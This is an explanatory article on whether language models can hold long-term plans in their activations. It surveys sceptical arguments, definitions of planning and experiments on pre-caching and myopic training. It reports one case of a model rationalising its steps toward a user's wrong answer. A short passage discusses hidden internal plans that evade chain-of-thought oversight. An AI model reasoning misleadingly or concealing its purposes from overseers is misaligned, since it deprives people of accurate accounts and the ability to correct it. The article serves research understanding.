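# Can language models hold long-term plans internally?

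## The question and the argument behind it

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Programmers also use the models as agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, such as searching the web, running code or editing files. This work involves plans, but it is hard to tell where they are. They may exist inside the network while it runs, or only in the text the model writes and the software around it. In the second case, the model itself would do no long-term planning.

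### How a language model produces text

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The sentence "She took an umbrella because the sky was dark" might become ten tokens, two for "umbrella" and one for each of the other words.

Developers train a model by next-token prediction. The network receives "She took an" and assigns a probability to every token on the list. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that fix how it behaves, so that the token that actually followed gets a slightly higher probability next time. It does this at every position in an enormous body of text. For a text with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the quantity that training pushes up is

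log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where each P is the probability that the model gives to the true token after seeing the true tokens before it. That last condition matters, and Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, insist on keeping training apart from generation because of it. In training, a model that favours "apple" after "She took an" still receives the real "umbrella" as input for its next prediction. In generation there is no real text to fall back on. If the model produces "apple", then "apple" joins the input and the rest of the sentence has to follow from it.

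Researchers call one run of the network a forward pass. The network first turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers, often several dozen, then transforms these lists in a fixed order. The numbers at each layer and position are the model's activations. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention lets the network use information from earlier positions, so at "dark" it can draw on what it computed at "umbrella" and "sky". It cannot draw on later positions, since at "umbrella" the word "dark" does not exist yet. The network uses the activations at the last position to compute the probabilities for the next token. A program then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

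The software stores some of the network's earlier results to avoid repeating a lot of computation for each new token. For every token and every layer, attention uses a "key", which helps determine how strongly later positions draw on that token, and a "value", which is the information they get from it. The stored keys and values form the key-value cache. When the network processes "dark", it reads the keys and values for "umbrella" from the cache instead of computing them again. One of the points in dispute is how much information this cache carries beyond the text itself.

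The context window is the stretch of text that a model can take into account at once. In many recent models it can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, but text outside it has no effect unless something puts it back in. A model can also write text within the window for its own later use. If it is given the umbrella sentence and asked what the weather will be, it may first write that people take umbrellas when they expect rain, and then answer. This kind of text, written before the answer and sometimes hidden from the user, is called a chain of thought.

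An agent program runs the model in a loop. Suppose the goal is to pack for a week away. The program sends the model the goal and a list of tools, and the model produces text requesting the weather forecast. The program fetches the forecast, adds it to the text and calls the model again. The program may also keep a file that reads "check forecast, take umbrella, find passport" and include it in every call. AutoGPT, which became popular in 2023, was an early example of an agent program.

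The file in that example is a written plan, since it exists as text. An internal plan would be a representation in the model's activations of something it will produce later, and would shape what it produces before then. The word "an" in the umbrella sentence may reflect a small plan of this kind. English puts "an" only before a vowel sound, so a person who writes "an" has usually settled on the noun. A model that writes "an" may likewise have computed "umbrella" already, or it may have produced "an" for some other reason and then found a noun to fit. The output looks the same either way. Such a plan would extend only one word ahead, whereas the controversy is mostly about plans that would have to last for thousands of tokens or for days of work.

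### The sceptical argument

Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a growing belief that a next-token predictor is only an "impressive improv artist". The case against long-term internal plans has four premises.

1. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token from a limited window of text. It does not reward preparation for the distant future.
2. Between one step and the next, the model retains nothing but text.
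3. Dynamic planning, which means keeping a goal, working out steps towards it and revising them as circumstances change, needs retained state and many steps of computation.
4. Where language model systems do pursue long goals, an outside program holds the plan.

The conclusion is that the model itself holds no long-term plan.

These premises differ a good deal in strength. If a model keeps nothing but text, and planning needs more than text, then an internal long-term plan is impossible however the model is trained. The point about training would show only that such plans are unlikely to develop. The point about outside programs defends the argument against the obvious counterexample of an agent that has been working towards the same goal for hours.

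Few writers state all four. The training premise usually appears as a puzzle. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), for example, contrasts the apparent short-sightedness of next-token training with the long, coherent texts that models write and the problems they solve. *Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling* (2024) adds the complaint that language models have no explicit mechanism for using computation time to plan text that is still far off.

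*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states the claim about retained state perhaps most bluntly. It describes a model as a function from past tokens to probabilities, with no hidden "mind state" behind it. Any strategies arise within that function's computation and "are cleared at each step".

*Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) extends the same idea to agents. An ordinary software agent updates an internal state after each step, while a language model may only write "textual placeholders of state", and one contradictory token among them can undo the whole plan. On this view, adding a memory store makes no essential difference, because people still infer what they call the agent's state of mind from its outputs.

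Researchers found that models' performance fell sharply as planning problems grew more complex. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) recounts how this finding motivated methods that move the planning out of the model or search over several candidate lines of reasoning. Some of the systems that plan best may therefore have an external planner because their designers did not trust the model to plan.

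### Early statements

Such doubts predate chatbots' reputation for failing at puzzles. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) expressed optimism about what a model could learn from text about people's beliefs and goals, but listed long-term memory and planning among the components that an agent would still lack. It argued that some of these would need new modelling techniques.

What gave the argument its public form was a set of tests on GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in March 2023. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research had studied a pre-release version and found its performance remarkable in most areas, with planning as a notable exception. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Can an A.I. Make Plans?*, an article for The New Yorker in March 2024, retold three of their tests:

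- The researchers gave GPT-4 the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 and asked it to change one number on the left so that the result would be 106. A person notices that the sum has to rise by 14, which is two more sevens, and turns the 4 into a 6. GPT-4 gave a wrong answer.
- They explained the rules of the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves disks between three rods one at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. They chose a position that takes five moves to solve, and GPT-4 got it wrong.
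- They asked for a short poem whose last line repeats the words of the first in reverse order, with every line making sense. GPT-4 began with "I heard his voice across the crowd" and so had to end with "Crowd the across voice his heard I".

The poem is the most telling of these examples because the mistake happens in the first line but shows only in the last. For the ending to make sense, the first line must also make sense in reverse word order. Newport thought of such a line, "Darkness requires light", in under a minute. Bubeck's team attributed GPT-4's failure to "a local and greedy process of generating the next word".

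Others reported the same weakness. Newport cites a paper from a leading AI conference in December 2023 that tested several models on stacking coloured blocks in a given order and scheduling shipments between cities. GPT-4 did best, succeeding 12% of the time. In the same month, Willison (2023) quoted the AI researcher Jeremy Howard as saying that the "planning piece" was missing and that models failed terribly at problems that require backtracking unless they had seen something similar in training. *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) called it naive to expect general-purpose language models to plan with any success.

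These are observations about outputs. A bad poem shows that GPT-4 did not look far enough ahead on that occasion with that prompt, but not whether the network was incapable of doing so or had merely not learned to do it reliably. The puzzles also require looking only a few lines of verse or a handful of moves ahead, so they bear on long-term plans only indirectly, in that a model that cannot plan over such a short span presumably cannot plan over a much longer one.

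Newport filled that gap with a claim about architecture. The puzzles all require a person to simulate the future, and Newport held that a language model never will, because its architecture is "static and feedforward, incapable of recurrence or iteration". "Feedforward" means that information passes through the layers once, from first to last. In Newport's view, neither greater size nor different training could fix this, and systems that plan would have to combine a language model with separate planning programs. A reader of Newport's newsletter objected that only the production of a single token is feedforward. Each token goes back into the input, which creates a loop, and one can ask ChatGPT to write a plan and then follow it. The sceptic's argument therefore depends on the premise that this loop carries only text, and that text is not enough. Newport restated the position in a later essay,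 *When it Comes to AI*, writing that a language model has "no spontaneous or ongoing computation, and no updatable model of its world".

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, reached a similar conclusion by considering how much computation models use. In a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he argued that people plan what they are going to say before they say it, whereas a language model will "spit out one token after the other without planning the answer". As evidence, he said that a model spends the same computation on every token. The computation spent on an answer is the size of the network, whether it has 36 layers or 92, multiplied by the number of tokens, regardless of whether the question is easy, hard or impossible. In Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024), LeCun contrasted this with search, the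 classical AI method of exploring many possible moves or routes and choosing the best, which takes as many steps as the problem needs.

LeCun's favourite example is a trip from New York to Paris. The goal splits into getting to the airport and catching a plane. Getting to the airport means going down to the street and hailing a taxi, and going down to the street means standing up from a chair and walking to the elevator. Too much is unknown for a traveller to plan every muscle movement in advance, so travellers plan coarsely, start to act and replan on the way. According to LeCun, nobody in AI knew how to train a system to learn the levels of description that such planning requires. He accepted that language models could produce the upper levels of the plan, those that words can describe, if their training had included similar plans. But he thought they would fail in a situation unlike anything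 in their training.

Another of LeCun's arguments often goes by the same name, with the slogan that autoregressive models are "doomed". ("Autoregressive" means that a model's own output becomes its input.) Suppose that each token has a small probability ε of making the answer wrong, and that errors are independent, which LeCun called a very strong assumption. The probability that an answer of n tokens contains no error is then (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01 and n = 200, it is about 13%. As Bachmann and Nagarajan point out, this describes a failure to carry out a plan. A model could have learned a good plan and still make mistakes while executing it, and a program that checked for errors and backtracked might correct them. The calculation therefore does not show that the model holds no plan.

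Newer models have long overtaken GPT-4, so its block-stacking scores are a poor guide to what a system of late 2026 can do. The argument is still current because most of it concerns how models work, though its defenders have partly changed it. LeCun, who has since left Meta to found the company AMI Labs, still considers language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. But in October 2026, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Korea Herald report, he granted that next-word prediction does very well in programming and mathematics, and based his case on the physical world, which is much harder to predict than text. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) defends the version about planning, attributing language models' "horizon myopia" in a planning experiment to the lack of a persistently updated internal state, but warns that one controlled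 experiment does not settle the general question.

### Why the answer matters

Where the plan is held determines what to measure when judging what AI systems can do. If the agent program and its notes do the long-term planning, an agent's success on a week-long task reflects the model, program and notes together, and the same model without its notes might lose track of the task within an hour. Progress would then depend heavily on better notes, longer context windows and better programs. If models can hold plans in their activations, tests of the surrounding software will miss part of their planning ability.

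The other reason is trust. According to The Decoder, LeCun considers scenarios of AI systems deceiving people in pursuit of their own goals exaggerated, because danger arises only if systems become autonomous and language models, in his view, cannot truly plan. Developers and outside overseers also read what models write, including the chain of thought, for signs of what a model is going to do. If a long-term plan can exist only as text, they could look for it there, although the wording may still mislead them. An internal plan need not appear in the text at all. A model that kept a purpose through a week of work without ever writing it down would be far more worrying than one that chose the last word of a couplet before writing the first line.

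## What counts as holding a plan

LeCun's traveller to Paris keeps one goal for most of a day, splits it into stages and replans on the way. A model that writes "an" because it is about to write "umbrella" has chosen at most one noun in advance. People call both planning, and they sometimes use evidence of the short-range kind to answer doubts about the long-range kind.

### Carrying information and using it

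Many searches for internal plans use a probe, a small model that researchers train to read specific information out of another model's activations. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) define planning by this test alone. They conclude that a model exhibits "response planning" if a probe can predict some property of the whole response, such as its length in tokens, with non-trivial accuracy from the activations the model computes while reading the prompt.

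Activations carry a lot of information that the model never uses. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers from the model's activations, even though the task requires no planning.

More generally, a powerful enough probe may be working out the answer from the prompt, using the activations only as a copy of it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, a model's representations of a sentence contain exactly as much information about its linguistic properties as the sentence itself, since processing cannot add information. The problem is especially serious when probes predict properties of a response. Dong and colleagues always took the model's most probable token, so the prompt determined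 the entire response, and every property of it was predictable in principle whether or not the model prepared for it. Their probes had only one hidden layer, so the information must have been fairly easy to extract, but this doesn't show that the model itself extracts it.

The philosopher Cameron Yetman offers a way to draw the line. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent something:

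- the state carries information about the thing;
- the system can exploit that information;
- exploiting it enables behaviour related to the thing, and minor disturbances do not upset that behaviour;
- the state plays a causal role in producing the behaviour.

Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Someone navigating by the map relies only on the information about the streets, so for that person the map represents only the streets. Yetman's account covers only representations of how things are, whereas a plan represents how things are to become, but the same distinction can be made for plans. Information a model carries about a later word is part of a plan only if the model's output depends on that information in the right way.

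### Recall, search and revision

A model can use information about later text without having searched, which would mean considering several continuations and comparing where they lead. An actor who begins a famous speech, for example, knows how it ends and may pace the opening accordingly, but did not choose the ending. *Internal Planning in Language Models* therefore studies two properties separately. A "forward-looking" model organises its present computation around later text, while a "branch-aware" model represents several possible continuations before settling on one.

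*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a case between recall and search. Before Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, wrote the second line of a couplet, its activations represented both "rabbit" and "habit" as possible last words. This is more than recalling a single continuation, but representing two candidates is not the same as comparing their outcomes.

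The same work shows that a model can also use recall and reasoning together. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model reached "Austin" through an intermediate representation of Texas, and also through a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Attributing a given answer to only one of the two may therefore be a mistake.

The last word of a couplet is a fixed target that the model needs to keep for only one line. The dynamic planning in the sceptic's third premise requires more, including the ability to revise the plan.

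*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) lists five marks of an intention that the philosopher Williams takes from Michael Bratman's work. An intention has the function of making the world match its content, can concern distant outcomes, can be abstract enough to be fulfilled in several ways, involves commitment, and forms part of a wider set of plans. Commitment includes some resistance to reconsideration. This complicates the sceptic's demand for revision, because a system that reconsidered every decision at every step would hardly be holding a plan either. The test should be whether the system keeps its goal when the steps have to change. According to Friedman and Duede, Williams finds that the internal representations discovered so far have some of these marks but not all.

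### Where a plan is and how far it reaches

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call planning implicit if its representations are part of the hidden activations, and explicit if they are part of the model's output. By this standard, a chain of thought is explicit even when it is hidden from the user, because it consists of tokens. A plan saved in a file is also explicit, but it can persist across context windows. The key-value cache counts as part of the activations, so a plan held there is implicit.

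In practice, it is hard to distinguish a plan held in a model's activations from one written in its context. When a model reads "take umbrella" in its task list, its activations represent an umbrella. A researcher who finds that representation has not shown that the model would still hold the plan if someone deleted the list.

Claims about how far ahead a model plans are also hard to compare, because people measure the distance in three different units. Experiments on rhymes usually count tokens, since the target may be only half a dozen tokens away. Steps suit games and puzzles, and for agents the usual unit is the time a person would need to do the same work. No fixed rate converts one unit into another, so a plan can be long in one and very short in another. "Learn French, find a job, move to Paris" takes about a dozen tokens to write, has three steps and would occupy a person for years.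 A model may use thousands of tokens on a single step of a calculation.

### Two published definitions

Two recent papers define internal planning precisely enough to test. Both definitions require that a model's representation of something later in the text have a causal effect on what the model writes before that point.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) defines planning in terms of features. These come from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks the model's activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable word or concept. Suppose a feature is active at position t, the model is about to produce the token yₙ, and it will later produce the token yₘ, with t < n < m. The definition has two parts.

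1. *Future-token encoding.* Each feature has a direction, the pattern of numbers it contributes to the activations. Researchers pass this direction through the matrix that the model uses to turn activations into scores for tokens. The feature encodes yₘ if yₘ is among the K tokens with the highest scores.
2. *Precursor influence.* Researchers subtract some positive multiple of that direction from the activations at position t and let the model write on from there. The feature has precursor influence if three things happen: the next token yₙ changes, at least one of the tokens from yₙ₊₁ to yₘ₋₁ changes, and yₘ disappears from the output.

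Nainani and colleagues say the model is planning for yₘ if a single feature meets both conditions. They call it improvisation if a feature encodes yₘ but affects the output only immediately before yₘ. They label a case "can't say" if yₘ already appears in the prompt, because the model may be attending to it there, or if the subtraction turns the output into nonsense. They do not claim the definition is complete. For instance, it assumes that real planning always affects the tokens in between.

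The definition also leaves open how to measure the distance a model plans ahead, even in tokens. In one programming task, Nainani and colleagues traced the digit "2" in a formula to a feature active on the word "find" in the instructions. The planning horizon could be the more than 150 tokens between that word and the formula, or only the dozen or so tokens between the start of the formula and the digit.

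Hanna and Ameisen say that a model that has received n tokens of input is doing "latent planning" if it has a representation of a later token or concept that meets two conditions.

1. *Forward planning.* The representation causes the model to output that token or concept at position n + k, where k > 1.
2. *Backward planning.* The representation causes the model to output a context that "licenses" the token or concept, which means that the earlier words accommodate it.

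The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" illustrates the second condition. On reading "Texas", a model may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may prevent it from writing "Austin" later. But the representation probably didn't affect the word in between, "is", which the model would have written anyway. This is forward planning without backward planning, so it does not count as holding a plan.

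The definitions differ mainly in what has to happen to the intervening text. Under the definition by Nainani and colleagues, any change there is enough, even if the original words did nothing to prepare for the target. Hanna and Ameisen require preparation, which is closer to what people usually mean by a plan but harder to measure. Maar and colleagues test for preparation by taking the second line of a couplet, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removing the first line and the last word, and letting the model complete what is left. If the model produces the right rhyme more often than chance, the words of the line did lead towards that rhyme.

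### Five hard cases

Both definitions were written for language models, so two of the cases below apply them by analogy, replacing tokens with moves or purchases, and activations with thoughts.

| Case | Nainani and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| Writing "an" because "accountant" is coming | Not planning if read literally | Planning |
| A probe predicts the length of an answer | Not planning | Not planning |
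| A chess player recalls an opening | Planning if a later move shapes earlier ones | Planning on the same condition |
| A person follows a shopping list | Can't say | Usually not planning |
| A model rationalises an answer it was given | Can't say | Planning |

The "accountant" case comes from Hanna and Ameisen, who had models complete "Someone who handles financial records is". If a representation of "accountant" causes the model to write "an" and then "accountant", it meets both of their conditions. Nainani and colleagues' definition requires a change in one of the tokens between the next token and the planned one. Here the next token is "an" and "accountant" directly follows it, so there is no token between them and the requirement cannot be met. This is probably unintended, since Nainani and colleagues say elsewhere that their criteria work at any distance of one token or more.

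Hanna and Ameisen also consider a more substantial objection. A model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit, in which case choosing it involves no planning. They reply that models also choose "is" to fit the upcoming "1" in "there is 1 dog left", where the words are much less likely to form a single unit. Some researchers apply a stricter standard, which would exclude both examples. They count only pre-caching, in which preparing for later words makes the immediate prediction somewhat worse, whereas representing "accountant" in advance directly helps a model predict "an".

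A probe's success at predicting answer length satisfies neither definition, although it counts as planning by the standard of Dong and colleagues. Requests for essays usually get longer answers than requests for capital cities, so a probe could do well by recognising the type of question, even if the model had made no estimate of length. There is also no evidence of a causal effect, because nobody has intervened on the model. If researchers found and reduced a representation of length, and the model then wrote a short answer and dropped an opening sentence promising five sections, Hanna and Ameisen's definition could apply, provided that length counts as a concept. The other definition would still not fit easily, because it requires a particular future token.

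Whether the chess player is planning depends on how the memory works. The player might move a knight and then a bishop to clear the way for castling. If removing the thought of castling would change both moves, as well as the castling itself, this is planning under both definitions, even if the player learned the whole sequence from a book. A player who remembers only which move follows which is more like the model that counts in twos, and is not planning under either definition. Neither definition depends on where the target came from, so someone who thinks planning requires a choice between alternatives will find both too generous, and would do better with the idea of branch awareness.

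The shopper has a written plan and may hold almost nothing in mind. If the shopper reads "milk", fetches it and then reads "eggs", no representation of the eggs affects the search for milk. But a shopper who takes a trolley at the entrance because "watermelon" is last on the list is preparing for a later purchase, which meets Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. Nainani and colleagues would still have to answer "can't say", because the watermelon is already in the text. A shopper can therefore have both a written plan and a small internal one. If the shop has no milk, the list doesn't help, and the shopper has to know what the milk was for. The same question applies to language model agents that work from task lists.

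Lindsey and colleagues gave an example of the last case. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the cosine of 23423 and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model could not compute the cosine directly. It worked backwards from 4 and wrote 0.8. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", the model moved away from 0.8. The suggested answer had shaped the steps that seemed to lead to it, which is why Maar and colleagues regard such rationalising as both forward and backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen also treat it as planning. Under the other definition the verdict is "can't say", because the 4 was in the prompt. Excluding answers given in the prompt is a sensible precaution in an experiment, but a poor way to define a plan. People often plan how to reach goals that someone else has set, and a model that works towards an answer it was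 given is doing something similar, even if the result is misleading.

### The evidence each kind of plan would need

A probe is enough to show that activations carry information about later text if it outperforms a probe that sees only the obvious features of the prompt. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes a way to measure how much usable information a representation adds to a baseline. For a probe that predicts answer length, the baseline would include the type of question.

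To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the later word and the words leading up to it change as expected. Equally large changes to random features should not have the same effect. Hanna and Ameisen ran this kind of test on the animal in a short story, one of the properties that Dong and colleagues had been able to predict with a probe. When they replaced the activations at the end of one prompt with those from another, the model produced the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, so the probe had mostly found information that did not determine the animal.

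Finding several candidates in a model's activations would be some evidence of search, but researchers would also have to show that the model's choice depends on where each candidate leads. Unfamiliar problems are the best test because the model cannot recall the answer from memory.

To show that a model holds a revisable plan, researchers need longer episodes in which something goes wrong partway, so they can see whether the model changes its steps but keeps its goal. Friedman and Duede argue that findings about a model's internals cannot settle such questions without observations of its behaviour in many different settings. A state that looks like a commitment in one setting may be absent in another.

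To show that a model holds a plan in its activations and not in text, researchers must remove or alter the text that states the plan, including any hidden chain of thought, and check whether the model still follows it. They must also run the test over as long a span as the claim covers. Evidence that an internal plan lasts for six tokens is no evidence that one would last through a week's work, particularly if the agent program restarts the model with an empty context window during that week.

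## Whether next-token training makes models short-sighted

Training adjusts most of a model's activations to help predict later tokens as well as the next one, as far as its window of text reaches. The sceptic's first premise is therefore only partly right. It holds that training rewards a model for predicting the next token from a limited window, and does not reward preparation for the distant future. This is true of the model's output but not of most of its activations. The premise comes close to saying that training could never produce a long-term internal plan, which would leave little reason to look for one.

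### How a late error changes an early activation

Take the text "Lisbon is in Portugal" and suppose that each word is one token. The network makes a prediction after each of the first three words. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is the sum of the log-probabilities of the true next words with its sign reversed:

L = L₁ + L₂ + L₃

- L₁ = −log P(is | Lisbon)
- L₂ = −log P(in | Lisbon is)
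- L₃ = −log P(Portugal | Lisbon is in)

Let h₁ be one activation in a lower layer at "Lisbon". It can affect L₁, because the network uses the activations at "Lisbon" to predict "is". It can also affect L₂ and L₃, because attention at "is" and "in" can read what the network computed at "Lisbon". To decide how to adjust the parameters, the training procedure works out how fast the total loss changes as h₁ changes. This rate is the gradient of the loss with respect to h₁, and it has three parts:

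∂L/∂h₁ = ∂L₁/∂h₁ + ∂L₂/∂h₁ + ∂L₃/∂h₁

Suppose attention at "in" multiplies h₁ by 0.4 and adds the result to what it collects from the other words. If L₃ falls by 2 for each unit increase in that total, it falls by 0.8 for each unit increase in h₁. Training will therefore tend to raise h₁ in this sentence, even if h₁ doesn't affect the prediction of "is". After training on many such sentences, the network may look up the country as soon as it reads "Lisbon".

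The network may instead store only the name of the city and look up the country when it reaches "in". The derivation shows that training rewards early preparation wherever it lowers a later loss, but it doesn't show that models learn to prepare.

The top layer's output is an exception, because attention at later positions reads only from the layers below. The final activations at "Lisbon" therefore serve only to predict "is". The claim that a model is trained only for the next token is true of this last stage.

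A text with n predictions has n links between a position and its own prediction, and n(n − 1)/2 links between a position and a later prediction. For 64 tokens, that makes 64 immediate links and 2,016 links to later predictions, though each of the later links may carry little signal. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) measured how much of the gradient came from immediate predictions and how much from later ones during the training of Pythia-410M, a research model with 410 million parameters. The gradient from immediate predictions was consistently larger.

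### What the training signal does not reach

The training signal does not extend beyond the training window. If developers cut their texts into pieces of 64 tokens, training cannot reinforce a computation at the first token for helping to predict the hundredth.

During training, the model's own word choices also don't affect later losses. If the model gives "near" a high probability after "Lisbon is", L₂ rises but L₃ stays the same, because training supplies the real "in" regardless. The model therefore gets no feedback on whether one word would have led to a better continuation than another. It learns to predict text whose writers were working towards something, but it doesn't learn from the results of its own choices.

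People on AI forums disagree about what this implies for a model that runs for a long time on its own output. One view is that training should remove any habit of writing things for later use, because ordinary text contains few notes that a writer left for a future self, and a model that predicted such notes where none occurred would have a higher loss. The forum post *A smart enough LLM might be deadly* replies that a model generates no text during training, so feedback through its own output is "not directly penalized". Small biases in its predictions could then build up once it reads its own words. The post tentatively speculates that this would make the text more and more goal-directed. Training does discourage odd notes one token at a time, but it neither rewards nor penalizes the long-run effects of what a model writes.

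### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu and colleagues named two ways that information useful for later tokens can get into early activations. In pre-caching, the model computes something at an early position because it will be useful at later positions, even though it does not help predict the next token. Looking up "Portugal" at "Lisbon" would be an example. Breadcrumbs are information that is useful later but is present only because it also helps with the immediate prediction. For instance, recognising "Lisbon" as a place makes "is" and "in" easier to predict, and later helps with "Portugal".

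To separate the two, Wu and colleagues compared ordinarily trained models with "myopic" models. When a myopic model processes "in", attention still reads the activations at "Lisbon", but training treats them as fixed numbers. L₃ can improve how the network uses what it finds at "Lisbon", but it cannot change what the network computes there. This removes the incentive to pre-cache but leaves any breadcrumbs in place. The difference in loss between the two models is called the "myopia gap".

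They first tried an artificial task in which preparation pays. At each position n, a small two-layer network receives a random number xₙ and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the correct output is simply xₙ. If it is on, the correct output is

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small network. It is much easier if each position has already computed the sine of its own number, though that sine doesn't help with the position's own output. With p = 0.01, later positions never need about 90% of these sines, but the ordinary model computed them anyway. Its loss, adjusted for how rarely the switch is on, was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. A probe also found the sine of xₙ in the ordinary model's activations at position n. Because the probe could only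 take weighted sums, it could not have computed the sine from xₙ itself.

The effect was much smaller on language. Wu and colleagues trained models with the same design as the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each.

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieves 1.93 of that reduction, or about 94%. Breadcrumbs therefore account for most of what the earlier text contributes. Preparing for later tokens also does very little harm to the ordinary model's immediate predictions. Wu and colleagues trained another model only on the immediate prediction, using the finished ordinary model's activations for the earlier tokens. Its loss was 3.26, which is 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

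Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, larger models lost more when the backward signal was cut. They suggest that the larger models were "planning for the future" in a way that small ones could not. The comparison is less clean than the one with GPT-2 because it started from models that had already had ordinary training. Even the largest model is small by current standards, and all the texts were 64 tokens long. The trend is a reason to doubt that the GPT-2 result holds for today's models, but the experiment did not test plans that span thousands of tokens.

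The gap can also be large when a task requires more calculation than ordinary text does. Wu and colleagues trained models of the same size to multiply. When one number had four digits and the other eight, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%. In another test, they padded five-digit numbers with zeros to a length of ten. A padding zero is trivial to predict, so the network can use that position for other computation. The ordinary model multiplied 99% of these padded pairs correctly, while the myopic model's accuracy fell to 5%, from 39% without the padding.

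Pre-caching is not the same as planning. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) includes a task in which a model sees a series of random tokens and must then name the token that most often followed "A". The natural solution is for every position to record whether the token before it was "A". This record is pre-caching because it does not help predict the next random token, and myopic models failed to learn the task. But recording the preceding token is hardly planning. Many useful computations in a transformer, the type of network behind these models, work this way, with one layer of attention preparing material for another. The myopia gap measures all such preparation, most of which may have nothing to do with any particular future word.

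This may help to explain why Rofin and colleagues found a large gap in tiny models, which is unexpected given Wu and colleagues' results. On 64-token extracts from children's stories, the loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. The myopic models still represented grammar about as well, so the higher loss must have come from something else. Rofin and colleagues point out a third way seemingly useless information can arise. The network applies the same parameters at every position, so a computation that helps at one position will also run at positions where it doesn't.

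Rofin and colleagues then tested whether pre-caching explains why activations in Gemma 2, Google's language model, can reveal tokens several places ahead. It apparently does not, since the features that mostly influenced later predictions contributed less to this look-ahead than those that mostly influenced the next one. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, and it is good evidence about specific tokens up to about five places ahead. But many of the features with the strongest later influence concerned code and the formal structure of text. A feature that records an open bracket, for example, could shape the next fifty tokens without identifying any of them, and this test would miss it.

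### The star graph

A training signal that rewards preparation may still fail to teach it. Bachmann and Nagarajan make the best case for the first premise. They accept that a next-token predictor could in principle produce any text a planner could, because the probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities. A model that got all of those right would reproduce planned texts as faithfully as any other method. But they argue that next-token training can fail to teach a model the right probabilities, even on a very easy problem with plenty of data.

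The problem is to find a route through a star-shaped graph, in which several arms lead away from one central point. Suppose that the centre is 5, the arms are 5-2-9 and 5-7-3, and the target is 3. The model sees the connections in random order, followed by the start and the target:

7→3, 5→2, 2→9, 5→7; start 5, target 3

The correct answer is 5, 7, 3. If G stands for everything in the question, the loss on the answer is

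−log P(5 | G) − log P(7 | G, 5) − log P(3 | G, 5, 7)

The first token copies the start. For the last token, training shows the model the correct 7, so the model only has to find the connection that begins with 7 and copy the number it leads to. Neither token requires planning the route. The only decision is between 2 and 7. A model that guesses there and predicts the other tokens perfectly has a total loss of log 2, or about 0.69. When it generates an answer by itself, it writes 2 half the time and then follows the wrong arm to 9.

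In a graph this small, a model can easily learn the right method, because the correct choice is the number directly before the target. Suppose the arm is longer, 5-7-4-8-3. During training, the model sees 7 when it has to predict 4, 4 when it has to predict 8, and 8 when it has to predict 3, so each of these predictions is still a single look-up. But to choose 7, the model must work back from 3 to 8, from 8 to 4 and from 4 to 7 before it writes anything. A mistake at any stage gives the wrong answer, so getting two of the three stages right would earn no credit. With ten possible operations to try at each stage, there would be a thousand combinations.

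Training on the later tokens could have taught the model these look-ups one at a time, since working back from 3 to 8 is easier than working all the way back to 7. But the model can already predict those tokens by following the arm forwards, so training on them no longer teaches it to work backwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

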